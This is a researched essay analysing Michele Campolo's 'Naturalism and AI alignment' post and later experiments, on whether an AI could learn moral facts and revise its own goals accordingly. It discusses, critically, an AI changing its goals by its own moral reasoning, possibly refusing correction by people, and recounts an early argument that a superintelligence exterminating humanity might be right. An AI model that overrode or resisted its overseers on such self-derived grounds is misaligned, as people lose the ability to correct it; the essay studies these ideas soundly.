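# Michele Campolo's "Naturalism and AI alignment": could an AI discover moral facts and act on them?

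## The post and the debate it entered

"Naturalism and AI alignment" is an essay about whether an artificial intelligence could find out for itself what is right and wrong, and act accordingly. Michele Campolo published it on 24 April 2021 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Campolo also posted it on the Alignment Forum, which hosts research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse), and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

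Campolo has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and did research for four years at CEEALAR, a charity in Blackpool, England, that houses people working on problems effective altruists care about. CEEALAR supported the work on the post, and Campolo has since become an independent researcher.

Campolo argued that if people can learn moral facts by observing the natural world, much as they learn the facts of chemistry, then a capable enough artificial scientist should be able to learn them too. In that case, Campolo claimed, some possible agent would start out seeking knowledge and later change its own goals to fit the moral facts it had found. Nobody would have to give this agent human values beforehand.

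Few readers took up the idea. A June 2025 copy of Campolo's LessWrong page shows 5 points (the forum's tally of votes) and 12 comments for the post. A literature review on goal-directedness that Campolo had co-written three months before the post had 80 points and 21 comments. In a note added to the top of the post, Campolo reported that the best objection so far was "I am sceptical of this approach", and asked for an explanation from anyone who knew why it would fail.

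### Moral facts and how anyone could know them

Suppose a woman finds a wallet, keeps the cash and tells a friend, who says this was wrong. Whether it was wrong is a question for ordinary ethics. Metaethics is the study of what the friend's remark means, whether such remarks are ever true, and how anyone could know. A moral realist thinks that some of them are true regardless of what anyone thinks. An antirealist denies this, and might say that the friend was only voicing disapproval, was trying to describe a property that nothing has, or said something that is true only because of attitudes people happen to hold.

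Much of antirealism's appeal is its simplicity. As *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* explains, antirealists account for moral talk with approvals, plans and other states of mind that science can already make sense of, without a separate realm of rightness and wrongness. Campolo was writing for readers who found this persuasive. According to *Realism and Rationality*, it is not uncommon for people in the community around LessWrong to call themselves antirealists. A critic complained in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* that the forum's users largely reject robust moral realism, and are more confident in doing so than they should be when philosophers are divided. Neither source is a survey, but both suggest that the community leaned towards antirealism.

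Moral naturalists try to be realists at the antirealist's price. They hold that moral facts are natural facts, of the kind that people can investigate empirically, so that there is no extra realm to pay for. The name covers several claims, though, and a person can accept one without the others:

- **What moral facts are.** The wrongness of keeping the cash consists in something natural, such as the distress it causes.
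- **What moral words mean.** "Wrong" has the same meaning as some natural description, for instance "causes more suffering than happiness".
- **How people know moral facts.** People find out what is wrong by observing the world, as they find out what is poisonous.

Campolo's post depends mainly on the claim about knowledge, which Campolo calls epistemic naturalism. When a commenter asked for a fuller account, Campolo was unsure whether the idea matched any particular philosopher's position. This imprecision matters a little, because an empirical study of morality might also lead to an antirealist conclusion. Scientists could discover, by naturalistic methods, that moral judgement is an evolved habit with no moral facts behind it.

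The classic argument against naturalism is about the meaning of "good". In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore considered attempts to define "good" as a natural property, such as pleasantness. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", asking "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Yet people who understand both words can seriously wonder about the answer. Moore thought the question would stay open for every natural property, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

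The usual reply is that the last step does not follow. Before modern chemistry, a fluent English speaker could have wondered whether water was H2O. It was, but chemists had to discover this by investigation. So an open question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same thing. A naturalist can give up the claim about meaning and keep the claims about facts and knowledge, which are the ones Campolo needs.

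The reply removes an obstacle but doesn't supply a method for discovering moral facts. Chemists could discover what water is because everyone already agreed on samples of it, and the samples turned out to share a structure. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons pressed this point in the 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. If people on a distant planet used "water" for some other liquid, we would say they were talking about something else, but if they used "good" for actions we think are bad, we would say they disagreed with us. Moral words, unlike "water", seem to be used to guide choice, and a naturalist has to explain how observation could settle such a disagreement.

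### Value loading and the orthogonality thesis

If an AI cannot discover what matters, people have to give it values, either by writing them down or by having it learn them from humans. Many alignment researchers thought this process, called value loading, was unavoidable, mainly because of a view about how intelligence relates to goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named that view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. An artificial mind could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thought such a mind would be easier to build than one with human-like values, because its goal is so much simpler. He also argued that most agents will resist changes to their final goals, because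 an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. If he is right, a designer who gives a machine the wrong values cannot count on it to correct them later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and is among the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, writes in *Orthogonality Thesis* that people can fail in trying to build a nice AI, and that if they do, it will not decide to be nice of its own accord.

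Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, for any goal that an agent could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that building it is no harder than achieving the goal. To illustrate, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer people vast wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason just as well as these people.

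Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all of his future except Tuesdays, and who would rather face agony next Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be superb at getting what he wants, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

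The same move lets Bostrom argue that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if every fully rational agent would grasp certain moral facts, and grasping them were enough to motivate the agent. A machine might plan flawlessly but lack whatever other faculty is needed to grasp those facts. Bostrom also does not have to rely on David Hume's doctrine that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

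This defence narrows the thesis in a way that leaves Campolo's claim open. If some further faculty would let an agent understand moral facts and be moved by them, Bostrom's paper does not show that engineers could not build an agent with that faculty. Yudkowsky likewise describes the thesis as a claim that at least one possible agent exists for a given goal, and he denies that it requires moral relativism. Campolo used this point in the comments under the post. Campolo's claim is also that a certain kind of agent can exist, and the possibility of a paperclip-maker is no evidence against the possibility of a moral learner. The thesis does contradict what Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism, the view that knowledge of what is right must motivate any being that has it, but Campolo was willing to reject that view.

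However, an agent like Campolo's could be compatible with the orthogonality thesis and still be unlikely. Both forms of the thesis concern which agents are possible and how hard they are to build, and neither settles which goals a given way of building AI will tend to produce. One commenter on the post made this distinction and doubted that all goals are equally natural. If some goals are much more natural than others, an engineer can learn little from orthogonality about which ones to expect. Otherwise, an agent like Campolo's would be rare, and somebody would have to aim for it.

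Campolo wanted an alternative to value loading for several reasons. An AI that reliably follows its instructor could improve life in a democracy but make it worse under an oppressive regime. The designers of an AI that learns and combines human preferences must find a fair way to combine them and decide how much weight to give to animals. Iason Gabriel, in a 2020 paper on AI and values, had ranked the things an AI might align with, from instructions up to moral values as defined by an individual or a society. Campolo proposed a step beyond these, aligning the AI with what it ought to do as defined by the physical world.

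### Earlier hopes that intelligence brings morality

Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had once held a much stronger version of this hope. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he recalls that as a teenager he had built his own ethics by thinking hard, so it seemed obvious to him that a superintelligence would also be supremely moral.

By 1997 he had an argument, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs with some embarrassment. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *V(a)* the value of an action *a* if it does. The expected value of the action is then

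*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0,

and the second term is the same whatever anyone does. A person choosing between actions can ignore it and behave as though life certainly had a meaning. Humans have failed to find out what the meaning is, so the thing to do is to build a superintelligence that can. As for the worry that it might wipe out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or there is no right thing to do, and in the second case there is no reason against building it.

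Yudkowsky later identified two mistakes in his earlier view. He had treated value as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain, when only how the outcomes compare matters for a choice. He had also thought of "should" as pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. Without noticing, he had further assumed that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind is what humans mean by "right".

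According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky's change of mind took place from about 2000 to 2003. The decisive idea came while he was writing a science fiction story about a device that forces certain outcomes to happen without thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes comparing the device with natural selection and human intelligence, and seeing all three as processes that narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. Such a process needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a function that scores the outcomes. With a different function, it will steer toward different outcomes. In retrospect, he judged that his 1997 design would have exterminated humanity for nothing and filled the reachable universe with computers that had no programs to run.

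Yudkowsky gave up the belief that every superintelligence will be moral, a belief Campolo does not hold in the 2021 post. The recantation is still relevant to the post because Campolo has to describe a mind for which learning that something is right changes what it tries to do. He cannot simply assume, as the young Yudkowsky did, that "should" has this effect by itself.

The philosopher Peter Singer has expressed a more cautious hope. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), he reasons that if beings with highly developed reasoning are better able to take an impartial view, there is some reason to think that superintelligent beings will do the most good they can, even if humans make no special effort to ensure it. The argument depends on that first condition, which Bostrom's planner with a missing faculty directly challenges. Impartiality would not guarantee human safety either. Singer writes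 elsewhere in the book that the replacement of humanity by other conscious intelligent beings would not in itself be a catastrophe, considered impartially. For him, the question is whether AI would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including itself.

### Asking LessWrong for the case against realism

On 12 May 2021, less than three weeks after the post, Campolo asked the forum *What is the strongest argument you know for antirealism?* The question drew 58 comments, nearly five times as many as the post. Campolo also asked why people thought that nothing is valuable in itself, and how they knew that disinterested altruism makes no sense. Campolo wanted to guess how an AI would behave if it knew a lot about the physical world and had some control over its own goals.

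Many of the answers were about the burden of proof. Several people thought antirealism was the simplest default and had never seen realism both clearly defined and defended. One added that evolution and game theory already explain why moral claims feel objective, leaving nothing for moral facts to explain. Another argued that realism makes no difference to what anyone should expect to experience. Campolo had raised almost the same worry in the April post, which proposed AI experiments to give realists and antirealists something observable to disagree about.

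One person replied that disinterested altruism is senseless by definition, because it means acting as if you had an interest in something when you have none. This confuses not caring about something with not gaining from it. Campolo was asking about altruism that brings the altruist no advantage, and a person can care a great deal about a stranger without gaining anything. A better answer distinguished rational action from rational belief. Helping others makes sense if you want to help them, but altruism is not a fact about the world that good reasoning about evidence compels anyone to believe.

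In the most developed answer in the thread, a commenter challenges moral realists to explain how they know what is moral. The commenter imagines that the true source of morality is a set of stone tablets, and that someone finds an overlooked line at the bottom saying that torturing babies is good. Would the reader go along with it? Most realists will say that the real source of morality would never contain such a line, but the commenter asks how they can tell. Humans care about babies because of how they evolved, and would care just as much if the tablets read differently, so the feeling is no evidence of what is on the tablets. Replacing the tablets with the mathematics of cooperation helps only somewhat, since evolution sometimes favours animals that eat the young of others. Whatever a realist names as the source of morality, some physical process has to connect it to what people believe.

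This demand is hard to meet for anyone who places moral facts outside nature. A naturalist has a possible answer. If the badness of pain is part of how pain feels, then the badness is causally connected to the belief that pain is bad, because people learn that pain is bad by being in pain. An antirealist will reply that the sufferer has learned only how much he dislikes it.

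## Could an AI learn moral facts by observing the world?

The first half of Campolo's 2021 post describes an experiment in which engineers build an artificial researcher, called Scientist AI, that uses the scientific method to develop accurate models of the world. (Yoshua Bengio used the same name in 2025 for a different proposal, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.) Campolo's Scientist AI can study conscious beings in the physical world or in an accurate simulation. It need not resemble a person and could lack emotions and the usual human biases. Once it has learned a great deal, the engineers look inside it for moral beliefs.

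If the AIs find something like "pain is bad", Campolo counts this as evidence for epistemic naturalism, the claim that we can know right and wrong by observation. If they find nothing like this, or at most a summary of what people prefer, naturalism becomes less credible. Campolo expects people to dispute any single result, but engineers could then change the design and rerun the experiment more freely than researchers who study children or apes usually can. Campolo thinks opinions should then move closer together, unless the results vary with no clear relation to the designs.

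A positive result requires Scientist AI to believe that pain really is bad, beyond knowing that humans consider it bad. This distinction is hard to apply when scoring the result. Any competent scientist who studies humans will learn that they avoid pain and call it bad. Scientist AI could know all about these attitudes without sharing them, just as an anthropologist can record that a village holds a river sacred without believing that it is.

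Leaving out emotions also makes a negative result hard to interpret. If people learn that pain is bad by being in pain, a machine that has never felt anything lacks the crucial observation, and a naturalist could blame the negative result on that. In 2025 Campolo asked whether a mind must have good and bad experiences to judge that a world of misery is worse than a happy one, and left the question open.

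### How much a positive result would show

Bayes' rule gives a way to see how much the finding should change someone's mind. Let *N* be the claim that epistemic naturalism is true, and *E* the discovery of a belief like "pain is bad" in the AI. Then

P(*N* | *E*) = P(*E* | *N*) × P(*N*) / [P(*E* | *N*) × P(*N*) + P(*E* | not *N*) × P(not *N*)].

A reader might give naturalism a probability of 0.3 and the discovery a 0.7 chance if naturalism is true. The reader might also think that, if naturalism is false, the AI has a 0.1 chance of acquiring the belief anyway through some quirk of its design. With these illustrative numbers, the discovery raises the probability of naturalism to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.07) = 0.75.

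If the AI has read a lot of human moral writing, it could have picked up the belief there whether or not any moral facts exist. The reader therefore raises the probability that the AI would hold the belief if there were no moral facts from 0.1 to 0.6. The same discovery now raises the reader's probability that moral facts exist only from 0.3 to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.42) = 0.33.

| What the AI has learned from | Naturalism after a positive result | Naturalism after a negative result |
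|---|---|---|
| Observation, without moral writing | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Observation and human moral writing | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Campolo's remedy of repeating the experiment provides much weaker evidence if the AIs have read moral writing. Without such reading, two independent positive results would raise the reader's credence to about 0.95. If the AIs had read moral writing, even five would raise it only to 0.48, and those five would hardly be independent if the AIs had all read the same books.

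Campolo had in mind an AI that learns by observing and interacting, which sounds like the first case. But the conscious beings it observes can talk, and much of what they say is about how others ought to behave. The engineers would have to keep the AI from simply adopting those opinions while still letting it study the people who hold them.

### Objections under the post

One commenter compared looking for beliefs inside the AI to radical translation, which means translating a language without a dictionary. The engineers would see that one numbered feature is connected to another, not the sentence "murder is bad", and there would be no guarantee that either feature matches an English word. There might be a couple of hundred features close to "murder", and one that seemed to fit could stop fitting in unfamiliar situations.

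Campolo was aware of the problem and replied that the post's other agent, which acts on what it learns, was of more interest for alignment. People could at least observe what that agent does. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants a well-behaved AI, but it leaves the metaethical experiment without a reliable way to interpret its result.

Another commenter thought Campolo was assuming that the AI would be a realist. People can know a lot about the world and still reject the idea that anything is valuable in itself, so an AI could too, and studying morality empirically might well lead it to antirealism. Campolo's test allows for that outcome, which would count against the claim that right and wrong are knowable by observation. The objection is a bigger problem for the hope that a positive result is likely.

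For readers "allergic" to realism, Campolo added a fallback to the post. According to ideal observer theory, an action is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it, and Campolo claimed that engineers could build something like such an observer. Its verdicts might be useful even to people who doubt that moral facts exist. However, someone would first have to decide which traits make an observer ideal. If impartiality is included because people value it, the designers have still built at least one value into the AI.

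Evolutionary debunking arguments, like the one about the stone tablets, give a reason to think the antirealist conclusion might be correct, since evolution would have given people the same moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true.

In a reply to a reader of a later post, Campolo disputed that morality depends so heavily on evolved instincts. He noted that some people worry about the suffering of wild snakes and insects, even though these animals provoke instinctive disgust. Empathy may play a part, but Campolo thinks a person who lost all empathy would find it harder to care but would not stop completely, because the concern also relies on the ability to reason and generalise. I doubt this would persuade a committed debunker, who can agree that people extended their concern from relatives to insects by reasoning and still insist that evolution supplied the original concern.

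 The reply does show that moral thinking can go well beyond instinct, and even against it.

Scientist AI would have an advantage over humans as a source of evidence about moral facts, because natural selection did not shape it. If it came to believe purely from observation that pain is bad, a debunker would need an explanation other than natural selection. An AI that took the belief from human books would not have this advantage.

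The commenter also objected that early AI systems would do philosophy and reach interesting conclusions, but did not expect those conclusions to be correct. In the commenter's view, every moral theory so far is too vague, depends on the intuitions of whoever proposes it, or would be catastrophic if a powerful AI followed it exactly. For example, an AI following classical utilitarianism might kill everyone to make room for happier beings, because that would maximise total happiness. The commenter asked how anyone could know that moral reasoning tracks truth. If truth is the wrong standard for morality, designers must return to giving the AI human values.

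Campolo answered with an account of truth based on tasks. If someone plants a false belief in an AI's model of the world, the AI will fail at tasks that depend on that belief. On this account, a belief that serves an agent well across many tasks is true in general, or simply true. Light is almost everywhere, so a general-purpose agent should end up knowing about electromagnetism. Campolo expected some agents to learn, in the same way, that certain brain states go with pleasure, that these differ from the states of sleeping people, and that rocks have nothing like them.

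This works for facts about brains, but it is hard to see how it could work for the badness of pain. An AI that believed that people hate pain, but not that pain is bad, could still predict their behaviour and treat their injuries. The only tasks it would fail are moral ones, such as deciding whose pain to relieve, and judging success at those already requires a moral standard.

Campolo answered the worry about catastrophe by arguing that the AI need not have much power. It could be confined to writing text, and people could learn something from it if it rejected a common human preference or valued something nobody had considered. Confinement would limit the damage from a bad theory, but readers would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar moral claim was a discovery or a mistake, with little besides their own intuitions to guide them.

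### Asking language models what matters

On 27 April 2026, five years after the post, Campolo published *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you*, which collects about 20 to 30 exchanges with AI models. Most come from five systems: Perplexity Deep Research, Grok 4 Expert, Gemini 3 Pro Thinking, Olmo 3 32B Think, and a version of Mistral 24B called Dolphin, whose makers let it explain how to build a bomb.

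When asked for rational, unbiased reasoning, all five models tended to answer that some things matter, and they based this on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. They tended to give the same answer after first arguing for nihilism or relativism and comparing it with the opposite view. The order of the arguments did not seem to be the main cause of this answer. But when asked only "Does anything matter?", the models gave nihilistic or existentialist answers. In a few trials where Campolo asked for the view of the average philosopher, they put more emphasis on virtue and justice.

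In the most elaborate test, Campolo asked Gemini 3 to write its own prompt for unbiased moral reasoning. The prompt included instructions to doubt everything, to take seriously the theory that all moral claims are false, and to settle on a "Core Value Axiom". With this prompt, Gemini arrived at the principle of optimising the "Total Integral of Conscious Valence", roughly total good feeling minus total bad feeling. When Campolo asked for advice based on this principle, Gemini suggested a plant-based diet, a career in mental health and, for society, replacing GDP with a measure of wellbeing.

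But the prompt was not neutral. Its sample axioms included minimising suffering, preserving complexity, maximising freedom and "Nothing". While explaining how to use the prompt, Gemini had also described a hypothetical result in which the model rejects cosmic meaning and adopts the reduction of suffering as its axiom.

A later post from 2026 proposes a training procedure based on such conversations. Engineers start with a model that has had no training as an assistant, ideally one whose training text contained no ethical philosophy or politics. They train it to solve problems, from science to common sense, but give it no ethical dilemmas. Then they ask it to reason about whether anything matters and to propose a change to itself based on that reasoning. If the proposal seems sensible, they make the change and repeat the process until further changes make little difference. Campolo hopes this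 would produce an adviser that has its own reasons for the moral claims it makes.

Campolo tried only the reasoning step, in a two-prompt conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first prompt, Campolo told Claude to reason as an unbiased and "basically omniscient" observer of the universe. Claude had to make the best case that some things matter and the best case that value is a human invention or an error, and then decide how to act. It also had to write instructions that would make a language model behave accordingly.

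Claude favoured what it called "perspectival moral realism". On this view, a universe without minds contains no values, but once conscious beings exist, there are facts about what is good or bad for them that nobody invents. Claude mainly argued that pain is bad because of what it feels like, and that this explains why creatures want to avoid it. It treated evolutionary debunking as a warning that moral intuitions are unreliable. Claude reasoned that evolution also shaped the abilities people use in science, and that scientists found ways to correct their errors.

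The comparison with science is less reassuring than it seems, because scientists correct errors partly by making predictions and finding them false. Claude proposed careful reasoning, reflection and checks for consistency, but a person who starts from a false moral premise could do all of these and still not discover the error.

Claude also admitted that even if suffering is bad for the person who suffers, it does not follow that anyone else has a reason to prevent it. This gap matters because many antirealists would agree that a burn is bad for the person burned. When the woman's friend says that keeping the cash was wrong, the friend means that the owner's loss gave the woman a reason to return it, and Claude had not established any fact of that kind.

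In the second prompt, the user asked whether there was a better option than the instructions Claude had written, and suggested changing the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Claude agreed that this would probably work better, but said that users cannot do it themselves. It recommended shorter standing instructions for everyday use and told the user to question AI models' answers more actively.

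### What the answers are evidence of

Campolo considers nine explanations for the models' answers. The one Campolo finds most plausible is that the models have learned how the world works, including what pain and pleasure are like for conscious beings, and reason from that. The second most plausible is that they give the average ethicist's view, with some bias from the prompts.

Campolo has a fair argument against one rival explanation, that companies trained the models to say nice things. Dolphin gave much the same answers as the others despite its looser training, and so did uncensored versions of Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7. But removing a model's refusals does not undo its training on huge amounts of human text, in which people constantly treat suffering as bad. All of these models had that training, so they belong in the second row of the table above. Claude has an additional problem,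 because Anthropic says it aligns its models with documents that fit the constitution and with examples of good responses to difficult questions. Such training should produce thoughtful answers about ethics.

In its conclusion, Claude blames moral error on "our evolved moral faculties". This is a small sign of the human source, since Claude has no evolved faculties. The phrase comes from a human debate, and Claude's arguments about debunking and the strangeness of moral facts are familiar from that debate too.

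Another difficulty is that the prompt for Claude asked for a conclusion about how to act, which is awkward if the model might decide that nothing is worth doing. It also reused several lines from the prompt Gemini had written, so the two tests are less independent than they appear. Campolo thinks short questions produce nihilistic answers because they fail to trigger reasoning. That may be right, but the answers could equally differ because the long prompts steer the models. To find out which explanation is correct, someone would have to vary the wording systematically, run each version many times and have people who don't know which prompt was used classify the answers. Campolo calls the findings preliminary and invites others to replicate them.

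Campolo challenges antirealists to say what mistake Claude made, and why models that make progress in mathematics and science would reason foolishly about ethics. An antirealist can point to the step from "pain feels awful" to "pain is bad in a way that gives everyone a reason", which Claude left incomplete. The antirealist also doesn't have to think the models are foolish, because developers can reward a model for a correct proof or a program that runs but have no comparable way to check a moral conclusion. Success in mathematics is therefore limited evidence of success in ethics.

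Training a model on text that excludes ethical philosophy and politics would be a better test, but Campolo has not run it. Even that might not be enough, since novels, court reports and advice columns are full of moral judgements. Campolo accepts that no training text is free of bias and aims only to reduce it.

Campolo's hopes of 2026 are also in tension with *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*, published on 22 August 2025. There, Campolo called current language models a perfect example of AI that does not start acting morally, however much it knows, unless people give it moral directives or biases. The two positions are compatible if a model can know what matters without being motivated to act on it. In the 2026 procedure, people connect the model's knowledge to its behaviour by asking it to reason and then changing it to fit the answer.

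In the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a moral and political philosopher also judges frontier models "preternaturally capable at normative reasoning of a certain kind", while noting that many recent papers focus on their limitations. A participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* has moved away from the view that AI could easily become strategically brilliant without any moral ability. The participant now thinks that this is possible in principle, but that in practice the most efficient way to build a capable AI involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent.

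These are expert and informal judgements rather than controlled experiments, and they support a more modest claim than Campolo's explanation. A model could become very good at human moral reasoning, and even fix its inconsistencies, whether or not that reasoning describes any moral facts. It would be more surprising if a model reached a well-argued moral conclusion that was overwhelmingly rejected in its training text. Campolo raises this kind of problem by asking how to build an AI in the year 1500 that could explain why witch hunts are a terrible idea. The models in Campolo's tests had an easier task, because most of their training text already reflected the view that suffering is bad.

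## Would an AI act on the moral facts it learned?

Even if Scientist AI learned that pain is bad, it might never act on that knowledge. In the second half of the 2021 post, Campolo claims that if naturalism is correct, it is possible to have an agent that does act on what it learns.

### An agent that revises its own goals

Campolo describes an agent, which this report calls a "goal-revising agent", that starts out wanting knowledge, such as models that accurately predict future events. It can have several goals at once, even conflicting ones, and can give itself new ones. Campolo expects it to be somewhat messy, perhaps more like a human mind than an AI built for a single task.

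Campolo also describes the agent as having incomplete preferences, meaning that it has no clear way to choose between some pairs of outcomes. It prefers a world in which it knows more, other things being equal. It also treats its own preferences as an unsolved problem and is willing to adjust them as it learns.

Suppose an agent could learn something new about nerves by running a painful experiment on mice. An agent that cared only about knowledge would run it. The goal-revising agent prefers more knowledge only when other things are equal, and it may not have decided whether a mouse's pain counts against the experiment. If it comes to believe that the pain is bad, it can form a preference against causing it and leave the mice alone.

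Whether it does so depends on how it turns beliefs into preferences. Let *K* be what the agent knows, *P* its current preferences and *R* the rule it uses to revise them:

new *P* = *R*(*P*, *K*).

Two agents with the same knowledge and the same starting preferences can end up wanting different things if their rules differ. For example, an agent whose rule is to adopt any goal it believes is good for conscious beings would spare the mice. An agent whose rule is to settle every open question in the way that brings the most knowledge would run the experiment, even if it knew as much about pain as the first agent.

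Campolo wanted a rule like "act according to what you believe is important", and admitted that the hard part would be defining it formally without specifying any values beyond the initial ones about knowledge. Both readings of "important" make this difficult. If it means important to the agent, the agent may conclude that only knowledge is important, since it has never wanted anything else. If it means important in itself, the designers have told the agent to care about moral facts, which is also a value, though it specifies much less than a list of human preferences.

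In the comments, Campolo suggested that the design might need several agents working together. One would keep expanding a store of knowledge, another would look for "value" in it, and a third would choose actions based on what the second found. The difficulty is that the second agent needs some test for recognising value, since the facts about brains in the store are not labelled as valuable or not.

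Campolo compared the goal-revising agent to a growing child. Innate drives determine most of what a newborn does, but as people grow up they become more self-aware and do what they believe is important. The comparison makes goal change seem less strange, because nearly everyone has gone through it. But children start with much more than curiosity, and adults spend years praising and scolding them, which could be considered a form of value loading.

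The agent's first goal could also keep it from acting on the moral facts it learned. Bostrom's argument that agents resist changes to their final goals applies here, because an agent that wants knowledge can foresee that it will run fewer experiments if it starts to care about mice. The designers would have to make it willing to change anyway, and keep it willing as it becomes more capable. Campolo thought that research on goal change might also help with corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let people correct it. The overlap may be limited, though, because an agent that changes its goals based on its own reasoning could still refuse to change them when people ask.

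### What Campolo hoped to gain

Gabriel (2020) lists things an AI could align with, from narrow targets to broad ones. An AI could follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, or the preferences the person would have if they were rational and well informed. It could also serve the person's interests, or do what is morally right as an individual or a society defines it.

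Suppose a farmer tells an AI to cut the cost of raising chickens. An AI that follows instructions literally might crowd the birds until many of them die. An AI that follows intentions would realise that the farmer wants live birds to sell. An AI that follows the values of the farmer's society would treat the chickens as well as that society thinks it should, though that standard may be low. If the suffering of chickens is bad, the AI that Campolo added to the list would take it into account whether or not any human cared.

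The proposal's main attraction is that it might produce an agent aligned with all sentient life, as Campolo hoped. An AI that combines human preferences gives weight to animals only as far as humans want it to. Campolo added that even if people agreed on a way to combine their preferences, they could compare the result with what an unbiased AI had learned, and at worst they would discover nothing interesting. That is true if the AI only reports its moral beliefs, but the worst case is far worse if a powerful agent acts on them, because they might be false.

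Campolo raised the worry about oppressive regimes on the assumption that engineers had completely solved the problem of making an AI do what its instructor says. A commenter objected that this either assumes away the whole technical alignment problem or implies that an AI that turns the world into paperclips is fine. Many alignment researchers think the main difficulty is getting a capable system to do what anyone intends. The paperclip case follows because an AI that turns the world into paperclips on request has, in a sense, done what its instructor said.

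Campolo's point about dictators still holds despite this objection, because a dictator could use an obedient AI that works as intended. But the goal-revising agent faces the technical problem too. Its designers would have to make it interested in knowledge itself, not in something that merely resembled knowledge during training, and get it to apply the revision rule as they meant it. Engineers who could do all this could probably build an obedient AI too.

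Campolo also argued that many AIs would acquire the relevant knowledge anyway, because it is useful. Falsely believing that Tokyo is in China won't hinder someone travelling from Paris to Berlin, but it could mislead someone planning a trip around the world. The more varied an agent's tasks, the more it gains from accurate beliefs, so general-purpose AIs should learn much of what Scientist AI would learn, including something about what humans prefer. This is probably right, but an agent uses such knowledge for the goals it already has, as a con artist does when he uses what he knows about people's wants to cheat them.

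### Why the existence of one such agent proves little

A commenter on the EA Forum read Campolo as claiming that, if naturalism is true, a Scientist AI that can change its goals will be aligned. The commenter called this "dangerously wrong" because even an AI with perfect moral knowledge might ignore morality and act in its own interest, as psychopaths and many other humans do.

Campolo replied that the claim in the post was only that one such agent exists. That agent probably belongs to a larger class of aligned agents, but Campolo thought the size of the class was hard to guess because the description in the post was sketchy and far from an algorithm.

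The weak orthogonality thesis comes close to implying this claim. "Find out what is right and do it" is a goal. If people can discover what is right by observing the world, a capable enough agent could pursue that goal, so the weak thesis implies that some possible agent does. By the same reasoning, another possible agent finds out what is right and does the opposite, and a third finds out but keeps pursuing an unrelated goal, such as counting sand.

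An engineer needs to know how likely a particular method of building an agent is to produce a moral one, and that probability could be close to zero for every method anyone is likely to use.

This was the issue behind the exchange over Yudkowsky's orthogonality page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The commenter who doubted that all goals are equally natural had seen no good argument that "some noisy process for creating agents" would be as likely to produce one goal as another. If some goals are more likely than others, moral goals could be among the likely ones, but they could just as well be among the unlikely ones. Campolo gave no reason in that exchange to expect moral goals to be likely.

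Campolo also said there that statements of the form "All agents do X" cannot be exact. Counterexamples such as psychopaths therefore don't refute the claim, but Campolo cannot promise that any particular agent will behave well.

Another reader asked whether anyone could settle the matter without building a superintelligent AI whose goals are uncertain. Campolo thought so, because if a superintelligent agent of this kind would end up aligned, a less intelligent one probably would too. An agent near human level might be enough for a test. Campolo pointed out that some philosophers are already convinced that caring about conscious experience is the rational thing to do. An algorithm that worked like their minds would be somewhat aligned, and would probably stay aligned after further reflection.

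These philosophers are good evidence that such agents can exist. But they have human feelings and upbringings, and an algorithm that closely copied their minds would copy the effects of both. It would then be hard to tell whether the agent cared about conscious beings because of what it had learned or because of what its designers had copied.

### The view said to prevail on LessWrong

One commenter asked Campolo to defend naturalism against what the commenter considered the prevailing view on LessWrong. On this view, different agents pursue different goals. People also invent rules to help them get along, much like laws and etiquette, and strategies such as fairness and retribution are useful to almost anyone who deals with others. "Morality" is an ambiguous label for some combination of these things. There might also be golden rules built into reality, but there probably aren't, and they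 wouldn't matter if there were. According to the commenter, this is why people talk about aligning AI with human goals instead of making it moral.

Campolo answered by imagining an AI that knows a lot about the world and has some control over its goals. The AI doesn't believe in golden rules or divine commands. It knows that the world contains some strange things that have conscious experiences, and these seem valuable in themselves. It sees no other source of value at the moment, so it decides to do something about them. Campolo thought there was a non-trivial chance that an AI would reason like this, and asked how anyone could be sure it wouldn't.

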